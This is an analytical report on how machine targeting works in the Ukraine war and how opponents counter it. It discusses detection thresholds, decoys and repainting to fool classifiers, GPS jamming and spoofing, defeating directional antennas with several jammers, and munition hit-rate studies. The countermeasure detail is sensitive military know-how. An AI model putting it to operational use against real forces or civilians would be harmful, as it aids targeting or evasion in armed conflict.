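# How battlefield adversaries adapt to machine targeting, and what robustness evaluations miss

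## How machine targeting works and where an opponent can interfere

Machine targeting is the use of software to navigate to, detect, classify, follow or strike a target, with or without a human decision. The term covers both an artillery rocket that steers itself to a pair of coordinates and a small drone whose onboard computer finds a truck in a video image and flies into it. Armed forces worked on automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, long before the current wave of artificial intelligence, but machine targeting has only recently become cheap. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a camera-and-computer module for attack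 drones that costs about $50 to $100.

Most of the recent evidence comes from the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both armies depend on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's own camera. Both also jam radio and navigation signals with interference, and a drone that loses its pilot's signal usually crashes or drifts off course. One response to jamming is software that can finish the attack without the pilot, which the other side then tries to counter. A countermeasure is any change an opponent makes to reduce a weapon's or sensor's performance. It works only against something the weapon or sensor relies on, so radio interference, for example, does not affect a camera.

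### Three kinds of system

A satellite-guided munition uses signals from navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, to compute its own position and steer towards coordinates that a soldier entered before launch. It has no image of the target and typically contains no machine learning, so if the target drives off, the munition hits the place where the target stood. Something else has to find the target first. In a 2024 demonstration that CSIS describes, a V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew into contested territory, located a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles and relayed the coordinates for a strike by HIMARS, an American launcher whose standard rockets steer by satellite. An opponent can interfere with the satellite signal or mislead whoever supplies the coordinates.

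An image-matching seeker compares its camera's current view with a stored picture and finds where the two match best. The picture may show the ground, so that the match gives the drone's position, or it may show the target. A picture of the target is either loaded before launch or captured by the drone's own camera moments earlier. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, uses "machine vision" in roughly this second sense, to mean algorithms that let a drone store an image of a target and stay locked on the target even as it moves. An image-matching seeker doesn't have to identify what kind of object the target is, but it fails when the view no longer resembles the stored picture.

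A trained neural network is a program whose internal settings come from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers give it labelled pictures, called training data, and adjust the settings until the program's labels match theirs. The network can then label a vehicle that isn't in those pictures, if it looks enough like the vehicles that are. Nobody can tell from the settings exactly how close the resemblance must be, so developers and opponents both have to find out by testing.

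Real weapons combine these methods. Vermeer, which makes drones for Ukraine, uses a neural network to match terrain against stored imagery, its chief executive said in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a set of Euromaidan Press interviews from April 2026. It is therefore hard to tell which countermeasure would work against a weapon described only as "AI-guided".

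### One strike, step by step

In October 2026, an NPR reporter watched The Fourth Law test an FPV drone in a field outside Kyiv (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). A pilot flew the drone by control stick and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. A combat strike follows the same steps, but the drone carries an explosive. At each step, an opponent can try to change the signal, the scene around the target, the target itself, or the number of objects that look like targets.

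The first step is navigation, in which the pilot decides where to fly and sends commands that control the drone's position and heading. An opponent can interfere by jamming the signal. CSIS found that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and run larger installations that disrupt much wider areas. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module, has a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. Long-range drones can also lose satellite guidance, so some of them compare the ground below with stored satellite and terrain data. Drones that navigate by camera are vulnerable to changes in how the ground looks. Snow, for example, can confuse a matching program whose developers never prepared it for snow.

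The next step is detection, in which software takes video frames, often 30 or more a second, and draws a rectangle around each possible target. On a simple FPV drone the pilot does this by eye. An opponent can make the target harder to see with tree cover, netting, smoke or darkness. Distance also helps the defender, because a target farther away covers fewer pixels. If a camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and spans 90 degrees, then at 500 metres it covers a kilometre of ground, so each pixel spans about 1.6 metres and a seven-metre tank takes up four or five pixels. At 100 metres the same tank fills about 22. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable once a target shrinks to a few pixels, which is why optics matter so much. Differences in lenses may also explain why published ranges disagree. CSIS gives an average recognition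 range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 in good conditions. Two months later a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years said, in comments reported by the Institute for the Study of War, that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

The program then classifies the part of the image inside each rectangle, though many programs do this in the same pass as detection. It gives that part a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.87." The score is the network's measure of how well the image fits the label. People set a threshold in advance, and anything that scores above it is marked on the screen or, in a more autonomous weapon, attacked.

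Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the program to miss more real targets. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10 tanks and 1,000 other things that a program could confuse with tanks, such as sheds, bushes and wrecks. At a threshold of 0.5, the program marks 9 of the tanks and 50 of the other objects, which are false alarms. Its detection rate, the share of real targets that it marks, is 90%, but only 9 of its 59 marks, about 15%, are tanks. At a threshold of 0.9, the program marks 6 tanks and 5 other objects. The detection rate falls to 60%, but more than half of the marks are tanks.

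An opponent can interfere with the scores through evasion or decoys. Evasion lowers a real target's score by changing the target so that the classifier misses or mislabels it. Euromaidan Press quotes Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, as saying that after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, aircraft appeared with different coats of paint and with tyres on them, so that they no longer matched the preloaded image. A decoy is an object or signal made to be mistaken for a real target or threat, and it adds high scores where there should be none. If an opponent puts 20 decoys among the 10 tanks and they score as tanks do, the program marks about 12 of them at the 0.9 threshold. Real tanks then make up only 6 of 23 marks, about a quarter, but the detection rate is still 60%, so anyone who tracked only that rate would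 not notice the added false marks.

Ukraine's defence ministry says its longer-range drones can tell real equipment from decoys by geometry, surface texture and heat. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, which reported the claim in June 2026, gives no error rate. CSIS credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage, but also lists both among the main obstacles that ATR faces.

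The lock is the step at which a person usually commits the weapon. Its inputs are the pilot's chosen point and the current image, and its output is a tracked patch of the image. In the system that The Fourth Law showed to CSIS, the pilot flips a switch, a red square encloses the target, and control passes to the onboard computer. The pilot's choice need not be exact. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told the Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder in November 2025 that the guidance software is trained to recognise motorcycles, cars and so on, and will adjust to a car after the pilot sets a rough point from a few kilometres out. The software therefore partly determines which object the lock settles on. A tracker can also switch from the right object to the wrong one. Combat footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last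 moment and hit a pile of debris.

Once the drone has locked onto a target, it is in terminal guidance, the steering during the last part of a weapon's flight. It converts successive camera frames into steering commands. The Fourth Law's module runs one algorithm to follow the target and another to fly the aircraft, while a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The autonomous stretch covers only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and was 500 metres for the drone that NPR watched. Even this short distance matters, because a drone that locks on from 500 metres does so outside the reach of a jammer that covers 300. In a fully autonomous approach, no person makes any further decisions, although a VGI-9 pilot who still has a link can adjust the aim. The opponent's remaining options are mostly physical, such as moving the target, hiding it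 or putting an obstacle in the way. CSIS writes that the VGI-9 can strike targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but the manufacturer that the Institute for the Study of War cited said in May 2025 that such drones had trouble homing on moving targets.

The strike itself is less exact than videos suggest. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but perhaps not a weak spot, so armour still matters. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that engage their target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is correct only if the starting point was 20 percent. The study draws on dozens of interviews, some of them with the companies that sell the modules. Its estimates cover the whole flight of an attack drone, including the pilot's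 part, and do not measure how well a neural network recognises vehicles.

### What the 70% is a share of

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine gives some of the few official figures for recognition in *Smart weapons*, a statement carried by the news site ForUA (2026) on 20 August. The ministry says its Avengers Labs platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in the video streams of Vezha and takes 2.2 seconds to detect one item. Vezha is the part of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-management software, where staff watch live drone footage. The figures therefore describe neural networks that help people search video, not a seeker in the nose of a drone, which has a smaller computer and less time.

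The ministry does not say how it calculated the 70%. It may be a share of the equipment that human viewers logged. CSIS reports that several operators can watch the same Vezha stream and jointly record what they find, so such a log exists. But the calculation would then leave out any vehicle hidden well enough to fool both the people and the software, so Russian concealment could improve a great deal without changing the figure.

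Another possibility is a share of the labelled vehicles in a test collection. The Avengers team checks its models on a separate validation set whose footage does not overlap with the training data. CSIS says that for a given tank the set includes different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. A score on such a set depends on the mix of easy and hard cases the team chose. A commander would most like to know the share of all the equipment that was really there, but someone would have to establish afterwards what was there.

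A detection rate per frame can also be very different from a rate per vehicle. At 30 frames a second, 2.2 seconds of video contains 66 frames. If each frame gave an independent 2% chance of detection, the program would find about 74% of vehicles in that time. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the actual figure would differ. The ministry also gives no number for false alarms. In the invented example above, a program could reach 70% detection with a handful of false marks or with dozens.

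Other published percentages measure different things. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German firm that works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, and showed pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each. These figures are scores for objects the program has already marked and don't measure how many it missed. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, speaking anonymously to the same outlet, said that "our training models are not good right now" and that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot.

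### What is in the field in late 2026

In 2024 Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones, but Breaking Defense reported that only about 10,000, or roughly 0.5%, definitely used AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side had used AI or machine-learning drones at scale. It cited the manufacturer mentioned earlier, who called the technology "raw", and noted that both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that jammers can't affect.

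That assessment of scale is now out of date. By November 2025 Ukraine had rolled out dozens of AI-assisted targeting systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale spread of AI terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, which began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front that year. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, lists the Hornet, Darts and RAM-2X among the types with an autonomous terminal lock. In its August 2026 statement, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 70 systems in use that rely on AI and computer vision, and over 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. The 70 are designs, and the ministry does not say what share of drones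 at the front carry one, only that it wants the share to reach 100%.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's president, argued in September that Ukraine started using AI to search for targets before Russia did, but that Russia scaled it faster. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that he sees the danger in the Molniya, Russia's cheapest drone, which now carries AI along the entire front.

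The institute's other point, that the drones of 2025 could follow a target but could not tell targets apart without human help, has held up better. A year later, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* still found that nobody had fielded a drone that handles everything from route to strike, though Russia's V2U came closest. Further on, the same paper says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements cannot both be true under one definition of autonomy, and the definition depends on what is left for the human to do.

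### How far humans still choose the target

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Ukraine's official position is that its weapons do not meet this definition, because a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. This is easy to believe for an FPV drone with terminal guidance, since the drone has nothing to follow until the pilot marks a target. One FPV strike also still takes three to six people, by CSIS's count.

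The middle-strike drones are harder to classify. In the ministry's description, as Euromaidan Press relays it, an operator flies the drone to a target grid, and onboard systems then take over navigation and targeting. The software analyses the video, marks an object for tracking once it recognises a valid target, and steers the final dive. The description includes no step in which a person approves the marked object. An operator may do so whenever a link is available, or "the human decides" may have come to mean that a human chose the area and the kind of target.

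The second meaning already seems to apply on the Russian side. The Institute for the Study of War described a swarm drone that reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were launching it 30 to 50 times a day in test groups in May 2025. Beskrestnov says an operator can give an AI-driven drone a direction and the appearance of a warehouse, and tell it to attack the first one it finds.

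| Weapon | Who flies it to the area | Who picks the object | Who steers the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Ukrainian middle-strike drone, as Euromaidan Press relays the ministry | Operator, as far as the target grid | Software marks it; human approval unclear | Software |
| Russian swarm drone, as the Institute for the Study of War reports it | Software | Software | Software |

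Small Wars Journal (2026) relays an account of a Ukrainian test around mid-2024 in which 10 drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck with no human input into the final decision. The journal treats the account as unconfirmed.

The third column of the table matters most to someone trying to survive an attack. When a pilot picks the object, a pattern that confuses a classifier achieves little unless it also breaks the tracker's lock, and a decoy has to fool a person who may be able to check it against other reconnaissance. When software picks the object, a decoy has to fool only the software. Anyone who learns what the software responds to can then use the same trick on every drone that runs it until a developer retrains the model.

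## Jamming, spoofing and the move to onboard guidance

The best-measured contest in Ukraine between a weapon and the people trying to defeat it involves Excalibur artillery shells, JDAM bombs and standard HIMARS rockets, which use satellite guidance without machine learning. Their hit rates show how far a weapon's performance can fall once an opponent interferes with the signal it needs, though they don't measure how well a neural network tells a tank from a shed. This experience of interference helps explain why drone makers on both sides have tried to do without signals.

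### Why a satellite signal is easy to drown out

A GPS receiver computes its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, each about 20,200 kilometres away. Each signal is extremely faint when it reaches the ground. *Jamming JDAM*, an article by Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, puts its power at about −127 dBm, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

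The R-330Zh Zhitel, a Russian jammer that covers the GPS frequencies, reportedly transmits with 10 kilowatts, which is +70 dBm. (Withington's article prints −70, but its result follows only from +70.) Over 30 kilometres, the jammer's stated range, the signal loses up to 126 decibels, so it arrives at 70 − 126 = −56 dBm. That is 71 decibels above the satellite signal, or about 13 million times as strong.

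This calculation assumes a clear line between jammer and weapon, and that all the jammer's power goes where it does the most harm, so real figures will usually be lower. A receiver can also pick the satellite's signal out of interference thousands of times stronger, because it has the signal's pattern in advance. But the calculated ratio is in the millions, so the jamming could be much weaker than calculated and still overwhelm the receiver. Jamming also gets stronger as the weapon approaches, reaching a hundred times the strength at a tenth of the distance, and a weapon aimed at something near the jammer has to fly towards it.

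Jamming can hurt the side that does it. A powerful transmitter is easy to locate and therefore easy to shell, and it can drown out friendly radios. The independent military analyst Badhwar writes in *Tilting the scales* that Russian jamming in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion disrupted Russia's own communications so badly that the army had to scale back the jamming. Once the front stopped moving, Russia could place its jammers more carefully. The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* cites a RUSI estimate of one large electronic-warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front.

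### False signals, and what a receiver can do about them

Jamming leaves a receiver without a position, while spoofing sends it a false signal that makes it calculate the wrong one. The receiver measures its distance from a satellite by the signal's arrival time, so a signal that arrives a millionth of a second late makes the satellite appear 300 metres farther away than it is. A jammed munition can detect that it has lost the signal and switch to another way of navigating, but a spoofed one may steer to the wrong place without detecting the error.

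Both techniques also affect civilian navigation. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center reports that Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation on more than a thousand commercial ships in a single day in March 2026. Ukraine uses spoofing too. Its Pokrova system appears able both to suppress the satellite signals that Russian missiles use and to replace them with false ones. After Russia attacked with over 40 missiles in January 2024, Ukraine's air force said more than 20 had failed to reach their targets, at least some of them because of electronic interference. The Kyiv Independent quotes an electronic-warfare company's deputy director, who says Pokrova reduced the accuracy of spoofed missiles by 40%. That figure is ambiguous, since it could mean that 40% more missiles missed or that the average miss grew.

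Encryption is the usual defence against spoofing. American weapons can use M-code, an encrypted military version of the GPS signal, and reject anything without the right encryption. An expert whom Withington interviewed says an opponent who can't forge M-code may still be able to receive the genuine signal and retransmit it more strongly, though the article treats this as hypothetical. Encryption doesn't help much against noise, because a strong enough jammer stops the encrypted signal from getting through.

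If a receiver's antenna lets it tell which direction jamming noise comes from, the receiver can reduce its sensitivity in that direction and still pick up signals from everywhere else. It may lose a few satellites this way, but it needs only four, and there are often more in view, spread across the sky. An adversary can respond by placing several jammers around the target. Each one makes the receiver reduce its sensitivity in another direction, until fewer than four usable satellites remain.

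Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure changes in the weapon's speed and direction, and a computer adds these up to estimate its position. The estimate drifts because small measurement errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the computed position off by 18 metres after one minute and 72 metres after two, because the position error grows with the square of the time. RUSI gives the JDAM's accuracy as 5 metres or better with GPS and 30 metres on inertial navigation alone.

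Terrain matching corrects the drift by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile is less susceptible to jamming because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which matches terrain. Russian air defences still shoot down some of these missiles. Terrain matching suits a missile that flies a long route over varied ground, but it is much harder to fit into an artillery shell.

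### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS and inertial navigation and can hit a target about 24 to 39 kilometres away. Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* notes that its design dates from the 1990s, when jamming equipment was less sophisticated. Ukraine received its first shells in March 2022, according to the Kyiv Independent. They worked well for about a year but began to miss in March 2023. *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) reports that weeks passed without a successful hit.

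Ukraine's military studied how often the shells hit their targets, and the results reached the press in May 2024. The Washington Post, which obtained the confidential assessments, reported that the hit rate fell from more than 50% early in 2023 to below 10% over the following months. The New York Times reported that the research covered nearly 3,000 shells fired by M777 howitzers between December 2022 and August 2023 on the fronts near Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut. Confirmed hits fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. Both newspapers described the same Ukrainian research, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

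The exact success rate is unclear, according to the study, because crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and nobody observed where many of them landed. The small number of shells would make the rate uncertain even if every impact had been observed. For example, if crews had fired 50 shells in August and 3 had hit, the measured rate would be 6%, but a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17% could plausibly produce the same count, and even 17% would be a large drop from 55%.

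The unobserved shells could bias the 6% figure in a way that a larger sample wouldn't fix. If it is a share of all shells fired, then every unseen hit counts as a miss, and the real rate was higher. But for the August rate to have really been 55%, at least 49 of every 100 shells would have had to hit unseen. If the 6% is instead a share of observed shells, the bias depends on whether observers tended to watch the harder targets or the easier ones. It is very unlikely that either problem explains away the collapse, but they make the 6% too rough to show that one countermeasure is slightly better than another.

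The assessment attributes the fall to GPS jamming, and the timing fits, but the cause is somewhat less certain than the fall itself. Ukrainian officials also said that guided 155-millimetre shells from other Western countries became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and that the reason was unclear. Something else may have changed as well, such as how Russian units hid or moved their guns. Crews also had reasons besides jamming to give up on Excalibur, since each shot required time-consuming calculations and programming that an ordinary shell doesn't need.

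A widely repeated version of the story describes a much faster collapse. In March 2024, Daniel Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told a subcommittee of the US House Armed Services Committee that Excalibur had a 70% "efficiency rate hitting targets" when Ukraine first used it, and that "after 6 weeks, efficiency declined to only 6%" (Patt, 2024, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*). He was arguing that the Pentagon should update its software faster. The statement gives no number of shells and no dates. A footnote credits this and the other Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI.

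The fall can't have come six weeks after first use if the shells worked for a year. Badhwar, who traces the same 70% and 6% to Watling's interviews with Ukrainian personnel, doesn't mention six weeks and says only that the fall came after Russia had optimised its electronic warfare against the shell. The six weeks may have begun when Russia started that work. This could be consistent with the slower decline in the Ukrainian study. If jamming spread to the three fronts at different times, the hit rate on each could have collapsed within weeks while the overall average fell over months. The published figures aren't broken down by front, so this is a guess.

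Patt says more generally that a new weapon system's peak efficiency lasts "only about 2 weeks before countermeasures emerge". Excalibur doesn't fit that rule either, unless the two weeks are counted from well after its first use. Russia already had jammers that could disrupt GPS when the shells arrived, but it seems to have had more of them in the right places by 2023. The shell's good first year may therefore reflect how Russia had deployed its jammers more than the shell's resistance to jamming.

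The fall in accuracy also raised the cost of each hit. At $100,000 a shell, one hit in 19 (5.3%) works out to $1.9 million per hit, or about $1.7 million if the rate was exactly 6%. The reported earlier cost was $300,000 per hit, which implies that one shell in three hit. At the January rate of 55%, a hit would have cost about $182,000. So the $300,000 figure either comes from a period with a lower hit rate than January's or counts something else, such as all the shells a crew fired at one target whether or not the first had already hit. The cost per hit rose roughly sixfold if the starting point is $300,000, or tenfold if it is $182,000. Any unseen hits in the later months would lower both multiples.

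### Why some satellite-guided weapons held up

The JDAM's success rate fell much sooner after its introduction than Excalibur's did, but the JDAM fared better overall. The JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, and Ukraine received an extended-range version that glides up to 80 kilometres. According to The Washington Post's documents, the bombs surprised Russian forces in February 2023, but success rates dropped within weeks. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance systems in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July, but it was above 60% for much of the year. The documents, as reported, give no figure for July, so the JDAM's worst month can't be compared with Excalibur's.

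During the first slump, bombs missed by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. A JDAM should miss by only about 20 metres without GPS, so losing the signal doesn't explain a miss of more than a kilometre if the inertial system was working as advertised. The bombs may have started with a poor estimate of their own position, because engineers had to adapt them to Soviet-designed aircraft that were never meant to carry them. Spoofing could also produce misses of that size, but the assessment, as quoted, mentions only "nonresistance" to jamming.

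The GBU-39, a small American glide bomb that also uses GPS and inertial navigation, did better still. Nearly 90% of those dropped by Ukrainian aircraft hit their targets. The Ukrainian documents attribute this to the bomb's small surface, which makes it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept. That would help it survive air defences, but it is less obvious why it would help it resist jamming. The bomb was also new to Ukraine, which first received it in November 2023. Ukraine finished the assessments by April 2024, so the 90% covers about five months at most, and the JDAM's worst month came five months after its introduction.

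The same bomb failed when Ukrainian forces launched it from the ground. The Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) is a GBU-39 with a rocket motor, and Ukrainian officials called it ineffective compared with the air-dropped version. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said an adapted weapon, which experts took to be the GLSDB, "didn't work for multiple reasons", including jamming, tactics and logistics. Badhwar suggests that the ground-launched version did worse because it flies for longer. It can travel 150 kilometres, while bombs dropped by Ukrainian aircraft, which have to release them at low altitude, can reach only about 100. Drift grows with the square of time, so flying 50% longer without a signal more than doubles the error.

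Excalibur spends much less time in the air than a glide bomb and still did worst, so flight time can't be the whole explanation. Warhead size probably matters too. A 225-kilogram bomb can do serious damage at a distance where a 48-kilogram shell does little, so the same navigation error may ruin an attack with the shell but not one with the bomb. The Washington Post doesn't say how close a munition had to land to count as a hit.

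A senior Ukrainian official told the newspaper that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the war's second year. The same article reports that Kyiv still considers the rockets effective, though it says jamming can make them miss by 15 metres or more. These accounts could both be true of different targets, because a rocket that misses by 15 metres may still destroy an ammunition depot but would land in the water if aimed at a pontoon bridge. The Ukrainian assessments didn't cover guided HIMARS rockets, so there is no hit rate to check either account against.

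Ukrainian planners compensated partly by assigning more rockets to each target. If each rocket has an independent 50% chance of hitting, four rockets have a 94% chance of at least one hit. At Excalibur's 6% hit rate, a crew would need 38 shells for a 90% chance. Firing more is therefore reasonable when the loss of accuracy is moderate but impractical when it is severe. These calculations also overstate the attacker's chances, because rockets that fly through the same jamming tend to miss together. A Ukrainian battalion commander described watching by drone as every rocket in a HIMARS strike near Bakhmut missed.

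The other difference is that the weapons that remained in use, the JDAM and the HIMARS rockets, received repeated software patches. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv reported the problem with Excalibur to Washington and got no response, while an American defence official said that solutions had sometimes come within hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukraine also attacked the jammers themselves, sometimes sending drones against them before firing HIMARS. In May 2024 the US Air Force awarded a $23.5 million contract for seekers that let a JDAM steer towards the source of GPS jamming.

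Demand for the JDAM has continued. Janes reports that the US State Department approved the sale of another 1,532 kits to Ukraine on 5 May 2026, though the approval doesn't show how often the bombs hit their targets. Boeing and Saab, which make the ground-launched bomb, modified it to resist interference. An analyst interviewed for Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Shell shock* (2025), which reported on the new version, expected Russia to find a countermeasure within a few months.

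### How drones escaped the radio jammers

An FPV drone depends less on GPS than on the radio link that carries its pilot's commands and its camera's video. The basic version has no machine learning.

How long a drone lasts depends heavily on where it flies. Ihor Shutyi, who commands an electronic-warfare company in a Ukrainian brigade, said in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* that one of his brigade's Mavics, a Chinese commercial quadcopter, survived six months of missions near Donetsk in late 2022. In January 2023 the unit moved to Huliaipole, where Russian jamming was far heavier, and lost three Mavics in two weeks.

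Ukrainian jammers also worked well in early 2024, when drivers reported that Russian FPV drones dropped out of the air in front of their pickup trucks. At that point one jamming module covering frequencies around 900 megahertz was enough. By spring, Russian drones were using anything from 750 to 1,050 megahertz. By summer a vehicle needed four or five modules, and by autumn seven, which was more than the truck's generator could power. Infantry could barely carry the equivalent kit. The drones could still be jammed, but covering all their frequencies took equipment that was too heavy and needed too much power to use everywhere.

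Frequency hopping does something similar within a single radio link. The transmitter and receiver switch channels many times a second, in an order that both have stored in advance. A jammer must then either follow each hop or cover all the channels at once. If it spreads its power evenly over 50 channels, only 2% of that power falls on the one in use. According to CSIS, the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio, used fixed frequencies and performed badly in Ukraine. It had been built to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was not much of a concern in Iraq or Afghanistan. In 2024 the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone with frequency hopping and a stronger link, passed a test in Ukraine against seven jammers running at once, though CSIS doesn't report how much its link degraded.

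Frequency hopping makes jamming harder, but jammers can improve in response. RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* explains that modern jammers are increasingly software-defined radios, which soldiers can reprogram for different tasks. Software can also tailor interference to a particular signal, so that jamming it takes less power. Patt, again drawing on Watling, says a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement. He adds that units able to reprogram their own drones achieve about 50% efficiency, while those that rely on companies and long supply chains struggle to reach 20%. Patt doesn't define efficiency, and units with their own programmers are probably better in other ways too.

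A fibre-optic drone unwinds a cable about as thick as fishing line, which carries commands one way and high-resolution video the other. It uses no radio link, so there is no signal to jam or to reveal the drone or its pilot. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, dates the first large-scale use of fibre-optic drones to August 2024, when Ukraine's troops in Russia's Kursk region depended on a single supply road from Sumy to Sudzha. A single road suits these drones because the pilot can plan one route and wait for traffic. Shutyi recalls that in the following winter there was "in fact, nothing to counter them".

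A person steers a fibre-optic drone all the way to its target, so its success is not evidence for machine recognition. In some ways it counts against machine recognition, because the cable gave both armies a way around jamming that needed no AI. The cable has drawbacks. Shutyi says that people at first dismissed the drones as expensive, clumsy and limited by terrain, and Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Fibre optic drones in Ukraine* judged that radio-controlled FPVs remained more versatile, cheaper and easier to replace. The range of fibre-optic drones has been growing. Forces News (2026) reported that one Ukrainian manufacturer had published a video of what it said was a drone with a 50-kilometre spool.

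Fibre-optic drones have no radio link to jam, so defenders attacked the drones themselves and their operators, who are no less vulnerable for using a cable if the other side can find them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research group, describes Ukrainian teams that use cheap interceptor drones against fibre-optic ones, and Russian crews who responded by flying higher, painting their drones to make them harder to spot and taking evasive manoeuvres. Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*.

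A drone with onboard terminal guidance relies on its radio link for most of the flight and on machine vision at the end. This helps even where there is no jamming. A drone that descends behind a hill or a building loses its signal anyway, and video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, by which time a fast vehicle has moved on. Mex, the pilot Pavlov and Hunder interviewed, said of a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank that "without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it". According to the same report, industry figures think the software still needs improvement and depends on battlefield conditions.

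### How good is the evidence for 70 to 80 percent?

The most quoted figure for onboard guidance is the CSIS estimate, cited earlier, that the success rate rises from 10–20% to 70–80%. The study draws on interviews and doesn't give the number of flights, the unit, the date or the level of jamming behind the estimate. The Excalibur study looks much more solid because it had thousands of shots, known months and places, and a written warning about its own gaps.

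CSIS supports the estimate with another one, that a strike which used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two. This restates the first estimate, because a 12% success rate means an average of a little over eight drones per success, and a 75% rate means 1.3. The second estimate would be further evidence only if it came from a separate count, such as unit records of drones used per target.

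The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Compared with those pilots' rate, 70 to 80 percent would be an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times, which is still large but less than three or four times. If commanders gave the first guided drones to their best crews, part of the apparent gain is due to the crews' skill. The gain may also be largest for beginners, in which case the average would depend on who was flying.

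The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with onboard guidance. Jamming, bad weather and mechanical faults bring down 60 on the way, 40 lock onto a target and 30 hit it. The success rate is 75% of the drones that locked on, or 30% of those launched. A manufacturer could truthfully quote 75% and a battalion commander 30%. CSIS uses the phrase "target engagement success rate", which could mean either, although its estimate of one or two drones per target makes sense only if most launched drones succeed.

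CSIS seems to have in mind mainly the obstacle of radio jamming, along with pilots' lack of skill. Its explanation of the mechanism, that the drone locks on from beyond a portable jammer's reach, is probably right. But applying the number elsewhere would require knowing how many of the attacks met a portable jammer and how many met a wide-area one that cut the link kilometres earlier, before the pilot had found a target to lock onto.

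Results can be far worse against other defences. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI study in which Ukrainian officers estimated that about 10% of long-range drones reach well-defended targets. This is consistent with the CSIS figure because these are larger aircraft on much longer flights, and Russian air defences have many chances to shoot them down. Image matching helps some of them withstand GPS jamming, but it doesn't protect them from missiles. CSIS also doesn't say whether the vehicles in its 70 to 80 percent had covers or paint meant to confuse a camera, a natural countermeasure to drones that no longer rely on a radio link.

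## Paint, covers and patterns that hide a target from a classifier

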